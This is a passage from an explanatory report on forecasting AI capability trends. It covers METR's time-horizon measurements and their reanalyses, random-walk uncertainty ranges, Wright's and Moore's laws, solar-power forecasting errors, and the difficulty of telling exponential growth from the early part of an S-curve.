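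The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, tested how much errors in these times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%.

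The doubling time holds up so well because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every time horizon, which moves the line up without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. If METR's estimates were right for short tasks but twice the true length for long ones, Opus 4.5 would have 46 times GPT-4's time horizon instead of 91. That is one doubling fewer over the same period, so the doubling time would be about 18% longer. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR's stronger testers worked on the harder tasks, but didn't have the data to check it.

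### Is a longer task a harder one?

Under the logistic curve, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption, estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length, and recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

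Their version also predicted success better on tasks they had left out of the fitting. The improvement was largest for systems from around the time of GPT-4, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. They estimated each system's general ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's time horizons almost exactly. METR's line may therefore track ability quite well, even where the conversion into human time is misleading.

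This matters more for a forecast than for a description of the past, because METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours and nobody has measured how much harder a 167-hour task, a working month, is. AI could complete month-long tasks sooner than the trend implies if difficulty levels off again somewhere beyond 30 hours, or later if it rises more steeply. Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by METR that found only a weak relationship between the two for questions about videos, and another study that found the same across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

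### The November 2026 update

METR has since added much longer tasks, and in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements on the enlarged set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Time horizons were doubling roughly every 110 days, which is between the January figures for 2023 and 2024.

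Going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month takes 2.1 doublings, so at this rate a model with a one-month time horizon would follow one with a one-week horizon by a little over seven months. A forecaster shouldn't calculate a growth rate from the new measurement and the old one for Mythos Preview, though, because part of any difference may come from the new tasks. In January, new tasks and testing software raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

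The update also included tasks that a computer can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved AI at coding and mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts. This is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

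These results suggest that the time horizon shouldn't be treated as a measure of all research work. If research requires designing good tests and AI can't yet do that, there is a limit to how much faster coding can speed up research. METR did find similar exponential trends, at different levels, in several other fields, which is some evidence that progress isn't confined to software.

The result for test design is also hard to extrapolate. A count of useful designs can't fall below zero, so it could miss progress at the bottom of the scale, as a saturated benchmark does at the top. Models might be producing much better designs than they did a year ago even if METR's staff still reject them all. To detect such progress, METR would need to grade the designs on a finer scale than useful or not useful, and give the same assignment to older models.

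## Extending a growth trend and calculating its uncertainty

Once a forecaster has chosen a measure and a starting year, the easiest way to extend the trend is to draw a straight line along it on a logarithmic scale. This gives one number for each future year but no measure of how wrong it might be. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) presents a method for calculating a range instead and tests it on the costs of 53 technologies.

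### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of the measure as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock that can go either way:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the measure, μ is the drift and n is the shock. In the simplest version, the shocks are independent and have standard deviation s.

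When a forecast extends a line fitted through all the data, an unusually good year is a temporary departure, and the forecast returns to the line. In a random walk, the gain is permanent, and the next year's growth starts from the new level. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

The table shows seven yearly values of an invented measure.

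| Year | Measure | Growth factor over the year | Natural logarithm of the growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | | |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.70 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.48 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.64 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 2.44 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 43.2 | 2.70 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 1.48 | 0.39 |

The drift is the average of the last column, 0.69. This is the natural logarithm of 2, so the measure doubles every year. The standard deviation of the same column, s, is about 0.3. Since e^0.3 is 1.35, the measure should grow between 1.5-fold and 2.7-fold in about two years out of three.

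The central forecast starts from the latest value and adds the drift once for each year ahead. Over five years, the forecast grows 32-fold, from 64 to 2,048. Only the first and last values affect the drift, because the average of the yearly changes is the total change divided by six. An error in the latest measurement therefore shifts the forecast's starting point and also changes its slope.

### The range around the forecast

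If a forecaster has m yearly changes and looks t years ahead, the variance of the error in y is

s²(t + t²/m)

The s²t term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. Each future year adds s² to the variance, but good and bad years partly cancel, so the typical error from this source grows only with the square root of time. The s²t²/m term comes from not knowing the drift exactly. The drift is estimated by averaging m noisy changes, so the estimate has a variance of s²/m. Any error in it repeats every year without cancelling, so after t years the accumulated error is t times as large and its variance is t² times as large.

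The two parts are equal when t = m, that is, when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that point, most of the uncertainty is about the trend itself.

In the example, s is 0.3, m is 6 and t is 5, so the variance is 0.09 × (5 + 25/6) = 0.825 and the standard deviation is 0.91. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations in each direction, which is a factor of 5.9. The forecast of 32-fold growth therefore ranges from about 5-fold to 190-fold. A forecaster who ignored the uncertainty about the drift would get a narrower range, from 9-fold to 119-fold.

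Even the wider range is too narrow for so little data, as the table shows.

| Sources of uncertainty included | Low end of 95% range | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks | 9-fold | 119-fold |
| Future shocks and the drift | 5-fold | 190-fold |
| The above, and the size of s | 3-fold | 330-fold |
| The above, with shocks that tend to carry over into the next year | 1.6-fold | 640-fold |

The third row replaces 1.96 with 2.57, the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with m − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom, because six changes are too few to estimate s precisely. The last row uses Farmer and Lafond's estimate of how strongly a good year tends to follow a good year, a tendency that makes shocks cancel more slowly. Their formula for this is only approximate with so few data points. After six years of doubling, the next five years could plausibly bring less than one doubling or more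 than nine.

Only a longer history makes the drift more certain. Quarterly data would give forecasters 24 changes instead of six, but if shocks are independent, the variance of a quarterly shock is s²/4. Replacing s², t and m in the formula with s²/4, 4t and 4m gives s²(t + t²/m) again. More frequent data do help to estimate s.

The formula can also give a range of dates. In the example, the central forecast reaches 1,024-fold growth in year 10. With uncertainty from future shocks and the drift included, the chance that the measure is above that level is 2.5% in year 7 and reaches 97.5% in year 17. The range extends further after year 10 than before it because uncertainty grows with time.

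### Testing the formula on past data

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts. For each past year, they estimated the drift from the last five changes in a technology's cost up to that year, then forecast its cost up to 20 years ahead. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

The errors grew with time roughly as t + t²/m predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implied, so they added shocks that carry over. The carry-over they measured in individual technologies was too weak to explain the errors, so they chose a stronger value that matched the errors. The hindcasts are therefore good evidence for how the range widens over time, but less independent evidence for how wide it should be.

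Forecasts also improved as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the history from 4 yearly changes to 16. This supports the usual advice to use as long a period as possible, although that advice would have failed for internet traffic in 1996. Technologies tended to progress slightly more slowly than forecast more than 11 years ahead, but few had records long enough to test this.

The choice of technologies probably makes the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster halfway through such a record could have extended a promising trend, and the hindcasts leave out those failed forecasts. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining technologies are chemicals or metals, and many of the chemical records end around 1972, just before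 the oil crisis drove up the price of their raw materials.

Technologies whose costs fell faster also had larger shocks, with s roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the size of the drift. For a measure that doubles every year, that would make s about 0.55 instead of 0.3, and the range in the second row of the table would run from 1.2-fold to 840-fold. Measures of capability may behave differently from costs, but a forecaster who finds a very fast and smooth trend in a few years of data should suspect that the smoothness is partly luck.

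### Moore's law and Wright's law

A general form of Moore's law is the rule that a technology improves by a constant percentage each year. The law is named after Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Under the main alternative, Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

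Theodore Wright proposed the idea in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacturing. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) explains that he thought labour costs fell because workers gained experience and got better tools. He considered only improvements in making a fixed design, so applying his law to a technology that is redesigned every year goes beyond his original explanation.

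Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production. If w is 0.32, each doubling of x cuts the cost by 20%. If production grows exponentially at rate g, x is proportional to e^(gt). Cost is then proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a drift of −wg. The two laws therefore give the same forecast as long as production keeps growing at a constant rate.

This explains why it has been hard to separate Wright's law from Moore's law using hindcasts. In 2013, Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik compared several such rules on 62 technologies. They concluded, in a summary quoted by *Technological Parasitism* (2019), that "Wright's law produces the best forecasts, but Moore's law is not far behind". They also reported that errors grew at a typical rate of 2.5% a year. That figure refers to the square root of the logarithmic error, so it doesn't mean that a ten-year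 forecast is typically off by 25%.

A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. Forecasts from the two laws were usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so a forecaster gains little reassurance when they agree.

The choice between Wright's law and a trend based on time matters much more for policy. If Wright's law describes a cause, a government can make a technology cheaper sooner by buying a lot of it, but if progress comes with time, the government would only be paying the early, high price. It is hard to tell from past data which is right, because falling costs also lead people to buy more. The best test would be a technology whose production suddenly stopped growing at its usual rate.

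### Solar power: the plateau that kept not coming

Solar panels have one of the best-documented cost trends. Farmer and Lafond calculate that the price of a watt of capacity, adjusted for inflation, fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, to $0.82. The fall has averaged about 10% a year since 1980. If that trend continued, a watt would cost about $0.15 in 2030. They estimate a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

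Forecasts of how much solar power the world would install did much worse. The best-known come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook*. In the main scenario of the 2015 edition, yearly installations stayed below their 2013 level until at least 2035, according to an analysis reported in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), also in pv magazine, reports that the 2018 edition projected a decline to 90 gigawatts (GW) a year by 2035. The IEA's current figure for 2025 is 634 GW, about seven times that projection.

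Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher, made these errors famous with a chart that compares each year's scenario with actual installations. Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* reports Hoekstra's view that the projections had been too conservative every year since 2002. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* points out that the IEA kept raising its starting point to match the latest data but hardly changed the flat trend that followed.

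In Farmer and Lafond's terms, the IEA was using a random walk without drift. This is a sensible model for the price of coal, which has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, but a bad model for something that grows by 30% a year, because a flat forecast will be too low by a factor of 3.7 after five years and 14 after ten.

*IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (pv magazine, 2025) reports on a study of every edition of the International Energy Agency's outlook from 1993 to 2022. The study found that the agency's projections of energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections of solar power were far too low.

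The IEA's projections were scenarios, which show what would happen under particular policies, so any one edition may have been wrong because governments later did more. That explanation is less convincing when the errors go the same way for more than a decade, and it doesn't cover the IEA's separate renewables reports, which do contain forecasts. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* reports that the agency raised its forecast for growth in renewable power by 76% between 2020 and 2022.

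Extending the exponential would have erred in the other direction, by overestimating solar's share of energy. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and that at this rate it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. The same trend implies about 11% in 2025. Solar supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity that year, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Farmer and Lafond put electricity generation at about 40% of energy use, so solar's share of all energy was about 3%, less than a third of what the trend implied. They had offered the extrapolation only for perspective, and warned that production seems to stray from exponential growth more than cost does.

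### Solar power in 2025 and 2026

Solar installations reached another record in 2025, although the counts differ. The IEA first put them at 605 GW and later at 634 GW. The industry association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW, up 12% after a rise of 32% in 2024, according to PVTIME's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026*.

New solar capacity is then expected to fall in 2026. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 547 GW, down 14%, and the research firm BloombergNEF expects 556 GW. The main cause is a slowdown in China, which installed more than 60% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. A reform that year forced Chinese solar and wind producers to sell their power on the open market at much lower prices, and BloombergNEF expects China to install 37% less in 2026. It also thinks several large markets are approaching saturation,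 with more hours in which solar plants have to switch off to avoid overloading the grid.

This is the first fall in over a decade according to the IEA, in two decades according to SolarPower Europe, or since 2018 according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026).

Solar installations have plateaued, and this time the IEA predicted it. In October 2025 it expected installations to slow slightly between 2026 and 2028, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). Kumar reports in *Global Solar Additions Set for First Decline in 2026* that the financial information company S&P Global also predicted a fall. BloombergNEF, however, was still forecasting 649 GW in August 2026. BloombergNEF and the IEA now expect growth to resume in 2027, but only to bring installations to about their 2025 level by 2030, at 658 GW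 and 632 GW respectively.

Solar deployment did plateau in 2026, after the years of mistaken plateau predictions shown in Hoekstra's chart. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about AI forecasts, uses the solar scenarios to warn against calling a plateau too early. Its statement that "Every year, the amount of solar power deployed grows at the same rate" is no longer true, but its main argument holds because growth continued for many years after forecasters first expected it to level off.

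Total solar capacity can keep growing even when yearly installations fall. The world had about 3,000 GW at the start of 2026, so adding 547 GW increases capacity by 18%, compared with about 28% in 2025.

The expected slowdown in solar growth may finally help to distinguish Moore's law from Wright's. Total solar capacity tripled in the four years to 2026, doubling about every two and a half years. The IEA expects another 3,600 GW between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*), so the next doubling would take about five years. If each doubling cuts the cost of panels by 20%, Wright's law implies that the yearly fall in cost will shrink from about 8.5% to about 4.4%. Under Moore's law, the slowdown should not change the yearly fall.

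### When the process changes

The random walk assumes that the drift and the size of the shocks stay the same. Its range therefore allows for a run of bad years, but not for a government rewriting the rules of its electricity market. No one could have predicted the Chinese reform from the record of past installations. The range also does not account for physical or economic limits.

A change in growth that has already happened widens the range because it makes s larger. For example, Coffman and Odlyzko's figures show internet traffic growing much faster after 1994. If growth was steady before and after that change, s was about 0.8 for 1990 to 1996, and the 95% range for December 2000 ran from about 3,300 terabytes a month to 12 million. The measured traffic of 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month falls within that range. A range this wide is almost useless for deciding how much fibre to lay,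 but it would have shown investors that six years of data couldn't justify their confidence.

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts contain several such breaks, so the errors they measured include the effect of breaks in a typical technology. This is a good reason to use the widest row of the table, but a forecaster still can't tell from these errors whether a break is likely in the technology being forecast.

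For trends that nobody understands, an Astral Codex Ten essay suggests a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, under which a trend has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. In one simple version, a trend that has lasted a years has a t/(a + t) chance of ending within the next t years. The essay dates the current trend in AI to 2019 and so gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years.

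At the end of 2025, the rule gives a 5% chance that solar power's growth would stop in 2026 if that growth had lasted twenty years, and a 12% chance if it had lasted seven. S&P Global and the IEA made better forecasts by looking at grids and policy. For the invented measure with six years of data, the rule gives a 45% chance that the trend will change within five years, and the change could just as well be an acceleration.

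## Telling an exponential from the start of an S-curve

A range calculated from past growth allows for good and bad years, but not for a ceiling. In the discussion of *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one writer complains that people who use exponential models of AI leave out half the curve without even mentioning it. Another replies that people who try to use this fact in forecasts "tend to end up just as wrong as those who don't." Both have a point, because growth has to stop somewhere, but forecasters can rarely tell where from early data.

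### Why early data rarely reveal a ceiling

On a logistic curve, where the growth rate is r(1 − x), getting from a fraction x₁ of the ceiling to a fraction x₂ takes

(1/r) × [ln(x₂/(1 − x₂)) − ln(x₁/(1 − x₁))]

Suppose a quantity initially doubles every year (r = 0.69). Growing fourfold, from 5% to 20% of its ceiling, then takes about 2.2 years, during which its growth rate falls only from 95% to 80% of its initial value. If the rate had stayed at 95%, the quantity would have grown 4.4-fold, about 10% more. In the invented seven-value series used earlier to illustrate the random walk, ordinary shocks would typically move the result by a factor of about 1.6 over the same period, easily enough to hide the slowdown.

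A forecaster might still try to calculate the ceiling. The growth rate of a logistic curve falls in a straight line as the quantity rises, so extending that line to zero gives the ceiling. In the example, with a ceiling of 100, the doubling time is 12.6 months when the quantity is at 5 and 15 months when it is at 20. The table shows how a small error in the second doubling time changes the calculated ceiling when the first is measured correctly.

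| Doubling time measured at a level of 20 | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|
| 17.1 months | 62 |
| 15.0 months (correct) | 100 |
| 13.3 months | 290 |
| 12.6 months | None |

An error of less than two months nearly triples the ceiling, and an error of two and a half months makes it disappear.

This example assumes the forecaster knows that the curve is logistic. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* uses a disease to show why that is a strong assumption. Once half the population has caught the disease, half the people an infected person meets can't catch it again, so the growth rate halves. This gives a logistic curve only if everybody mixes at random. But people mostly meet the same friends, and they change their behaviour during an epidemic, so growth can slow in many other ways.

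*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which growth stays perfectly exponential up to half the ceiling and only then starts to slow. Two such quantities, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000, would be identical until they reached 50. Forecasters could not tell them apart using data from before that point, even if the measurements had no error.

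Something similar can happen when a technology spreads from enthusiasts to everyone else. Early adoption figures come only from the enthusiasts, so they may contain no information about how many other people will want the technology. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each with a small group making up 10% of the population and a large group making up the rest. The epidemics differed in immunity and incubation periods, but their case numbers were the same for 18 days before separating sharply.

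### Two simulations

In *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025), the applied mathematician John D. Cook tested how much of the curve a forecaster needs to see. Cook generated 16 points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at time 0, added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. Cook planned to repeat this 1,000 times for each range of data.

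| Data cover times from −5 to | Share of the ceiling reached | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | No answer |
| 0 | 50% | No answer |
| 2 | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

The software failed to settle on any answer with data up to the inflection point. Even with data up to 88% of the ceiling, when growth had clearly slowed, some fits put the ceiling 70% too high. Using more points narrowed the range of estimates when the software found an answer, but didn't help it find one when it had failed.

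This test is harsher than most real cases because the errors have the same absolute size throughout. At time −5 the true value is only 0.007, so a typical error is seven times the true value. Errors in a measure such as a time horizon are closer to a constant percentage, so the early points carry more information. A reader of Cook's post tried using far more data. With 10,000 points from the left end of the curve and some mild assumptions, the reader could estimate the growth rate to within about 10%, but still could not estimate the ceiling well.

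Sandberg and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they estimated the ceiling of a curve from five noisy points before its inflection point. The true ceiling was 1. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the correct growth rate. They conclude that knowing more about the process helps. But they also assumed in advance that the ceiling was between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely, and a forecaster of AI has no such range to start from. The middle of that range is 1, so their method would have given the right answer on average without any data.

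### Fitted curves tend to bend at the present

Sandberg and colleagues found that errors in curves fitted to early data are biased, because the fits tend to put the inflection point close to the date of the forecast. In one simulated epidemic, they refitted a logistic curve as new cases came in, and the estimated inflection point kept moving later until the real one arrived. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so these fits also tended to put the ceiling at about twice the level at the time of each fit.

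Part of the reason is probably that the data rule out an inflection point well in the past, since growth would have slowed visibly by now, but one or two final points slightly below the trend will look like the start of a bend.

Oil forecasters have made this mistake for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues collected the many later predictions of an imminent world peak and found that production had kept rising. These forecasters had plenty of data and a good reason to believe in a limit, because the amount of oil is finite. For COVID-19, a paper published in July 2020 predicted that new cases would peak that October and that the total would reach 14.12 million. By September 2021 the total was at least ten times as high. (Later waves and policy failures were partly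 to blame, but the forecasts were too low more often than chance would explain.)

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds the example of the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN's forecasters repeatedly predicted that the decline would soon level off, and each time it continued. They were right that a birth rate can't fall forever, but they couldn't tell from this when the decline would stop.

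Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound. A fitted ceiling of 100 would mean only that the true ceiling is probably 100 or more. They warn that this fails when growth begins to slow very early, because the fitted ceiling is then more likely to be too high.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons and found an inflection point in the past, on 6 June 2025. METR had tried this earlier and found one far in the future. A forecaster should expect such different answers from successive versions of one dataset if the data barely constrain the curve.

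Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They chose the curve's ceiling, steepness and inflection date to minimize the average squared error in the time horizon itself rather than its logarithm. This error was 27 for the sigmoid, against 340 for METR's exponential. If the units are minutes, the sigmoid typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

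Much of the sigmoid's large apparent lead comes from scoring the fits by squared error in minutes. Suppose a curve is 10% too high for a recent model with a time horizon of 150 minutes. The error is 15 minutes, or 225 when squared. If the curve predicts ten minutes for an old model with a one-minute horizon, the error is nine minutes, or 81 when squared. The 10% miss therefore counts almost three times as much as the tenfold miss. On a logarithmic scale, the tenfold miss would count nearly 600 times as much as the 10% one.

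When fits are scored in minutes, the choice of curve therefore depends on the last few models. Their time horizons happened to rise by roughly equal amounts through 2025, so the nearly straight middle of a sigmoid fits them well. METR's line was also at a disadvantage because METR had fitted it to minimise errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. It would have been fairer to fit an exponential to the minutes too. A logarithmic scale also suits time horizons better, since their uncertainty is roughly proportional to their size.

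Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say the comparison isn't fair, that their models have more adjustable numbers than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the data they fitted it to. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, is less tentative. The original title was a question, and the new one is a statement, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

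### Base models and reasoning

The paper's second model tries to explain why growth looked exponential. It splits a time horizon into two parts:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without extended reasoning, which improved as developers used more data and larger models. "Reasoning" is the ability to work through a problem step by step, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The reasoning term is zero for models without that training. Each term follows its own sigmoid, and because the two multiply, reasoning can keep the total growing after the base levels off.

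Ge and colleagues estimated that the base passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would do so on 6 June 2026. The average squared error was 204 with two sigmoids and 2,875 with two exponentials. The larger error is no reason to reject exponential growth. METR's simpler exponential scored 340, and a formula with two exponentials is at least as flexible, so it should fit no worse by the same criterion. It did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the models' success on individual tasks and then scored it in minutes.

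The two-part model also plateaus much later than the single sigmoid. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens after that.

### The models that came next

Ge and colleagues don't report the single sigmoid's ceiling, but the other estimates from 2025 give a good idea of it. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists time horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The fitted inflection point falls between those two releases, so doubling the two figures puts the ceiling between about three hours and three hours 40 minutes.

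When the paper came out, METR had already published a higher estimate that Ge and colleagues did not use. This was a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, added in December 2025. The interval around that estimate, given in *how to game the metr plot*, was too wide to rule out the sigmoid. The next estimates were harder to reconcile with the sigmoid. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added 11 days after the paper's date.

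| Model | Added to METR's chart | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 8 May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In January, METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, as part of a revision that raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same percentage to allow for this would put it between 4.8 and 5.7 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 begins in that range, so Opus alone might not refute the sigmoid. But the whole interval for Mythos Preview is above the range, so even with the higher ceiling the sigmoid was wrong within three months.

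The two-part model's forecast was closer but also too low. At the seven-month doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025, the time horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to just under seven hours by July 2026. Mythos Preview had passed that level two months earlier.

Astral Codex Ten gives Ge and colleagues first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". That is a little harsh, since their paper disclaimed any rigorous forecast, but the criticism of the curve is fair. The paper claimed that the inflection point had already passed, and the next few models contradicted this.

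Their failure still doesn't establish that growth is exponential, because new models can rule out a low ceiling but never every ceiling. If a forecaster can show that the growth rate has fallen by no more than a fifth, then on a logistic curve x is at most 0.2 and the ceiling is at least five times the current level. For AI systems that can do a working week of work, the ceiling would be at least five working weeks, but the forecaster couldn't tell from the same data whether it was five weeks or five centuries.

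### Four curves through the same data

A later reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, shows how much this matters for forecast dates. It treats METR's tasks like exam questions. Each AI model has an ability, each task has a difficulty that tends to rise with its length, and the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. Unlike METR's method, this allows two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

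The reanalysis compares four ways ability could change over time. Linear growth in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, with an estimated doubling time of 4.3 months. Quadratic growth in ability makes the time horizon grow faster than exponentially, while a power law can make it grow faster or slower than that. The fourth is an S-curve, in which ability levels off at a ceiling. All four fit the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

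| Trend in ability | One-month time horizon | 95% interval | 125-year time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
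| Saturating | Almost never | | Almost never | |

Each interval assumes that its own curve is the right one. Someone who reported only the linear row would give a 14-month interval for the one-month horizon, but choosing another row could move the date by ten months or leave no date at all. The intervals are also too narrow because the reanalysis treats the human times as exact, as it acknowledges.

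The reanalysis also fitted a curve on which ability becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date stayed close to the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The data were slightly more informative about the power law, which bent upwards when fitted. But this can't rule out a plateau, because a power law has no upper limit.

In the comments, a METR researcher objected that the reanalysis had used only recent models, and guessed that a straight or slightly upward-bending line would fit better if earlier ones were included. Adding models going back to 2019 didn't show which curve fit better, but it revealed a kink around the time of o1 that no single smooth curve fits well.

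The dates in the table look late if a month means 167 working hours. Starting from Opus 4.5's five hours at the end of 2025, a doubling time of 4.3 months leads to 167 hours in autumn 2027, about a year before the linear date. The dates make more sense if the table uses a calendar month, which has about 730 hours. On that reading, newer results don't settle the question either. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports, the working-week time horizon of November 2026 would reach 730 hours in about February 2028. That is well inside the intervals for the quadratic and the power law, and only a month before the interval for the linear trend begins.

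The scale used to measure progress can also make the curve bend. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, so a model whose ability improved at a constant rate would move quickly through that range and then appear to slow down. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to the task lengths could mistake this apparent slowdown for a ceiling.

### How long an unexplained trend lasts

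If the data can't identify the curve, a forecaster needs another starting point. In the May 2026 essay, Alexander defaults to Lindy's law, under which the seven-year-old trend in AI has a 22% chance of ending within two years.

The figure follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. Let f be the fraction of that life that has already passed, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A trend that is a years old will last a/f years in total. It ends within the next t years if a/f is less than a + t, which means that f must be greater than a/(a + t). The chance of that is

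1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

With a = 7 and t = 2, this gives 2/9, or 22%. The trend has an even chance of lasting at least another seven years, because f is equally likely to be above or below one half. Seven years is the median, although the essay says a trend lasts about as long again "on average". The average is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of enormously long trends.

Alexander illustrates the idea with a geyser. A visitor should expect an eruption within the hour after reading that the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, but not after reading that it last erupted 100,000 years ago. This works because visitors arrive knowing nothing about the geyser's timing. Applying the rule to AI is harder because it requires a starting date.

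| What counts as the trend | Start | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid improvement since the first GPT model, as the essay dates it | 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| The period of scaling up models | 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| The faster growth in time horizons | 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

The last row uses the change described in *METR Time Horizons*, where growth rose in 2024 from about threefold to about tenfold a year. The rows are consistent, because the fast growth could end while AI continued to improve at the older, slower rate. But anyone who quotes the 22% to support tenfold growth is applying one trend's age to another. A trend can also end by speeding up, as the older one did in 2024.

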